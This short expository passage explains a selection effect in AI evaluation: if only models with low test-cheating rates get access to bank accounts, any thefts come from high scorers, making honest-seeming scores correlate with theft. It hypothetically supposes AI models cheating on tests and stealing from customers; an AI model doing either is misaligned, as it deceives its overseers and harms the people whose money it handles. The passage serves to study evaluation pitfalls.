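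Test scores may also determine which models get the chance to do serious harm. If banks give only the models with the lowest cheating rates access to customers' accounts, any model that steals from them will be one that scored well. A researcher who compared cheating rates with thefts would find that the models that cheated least in tests stole the most, even if the test was an excellent measure of honesty.
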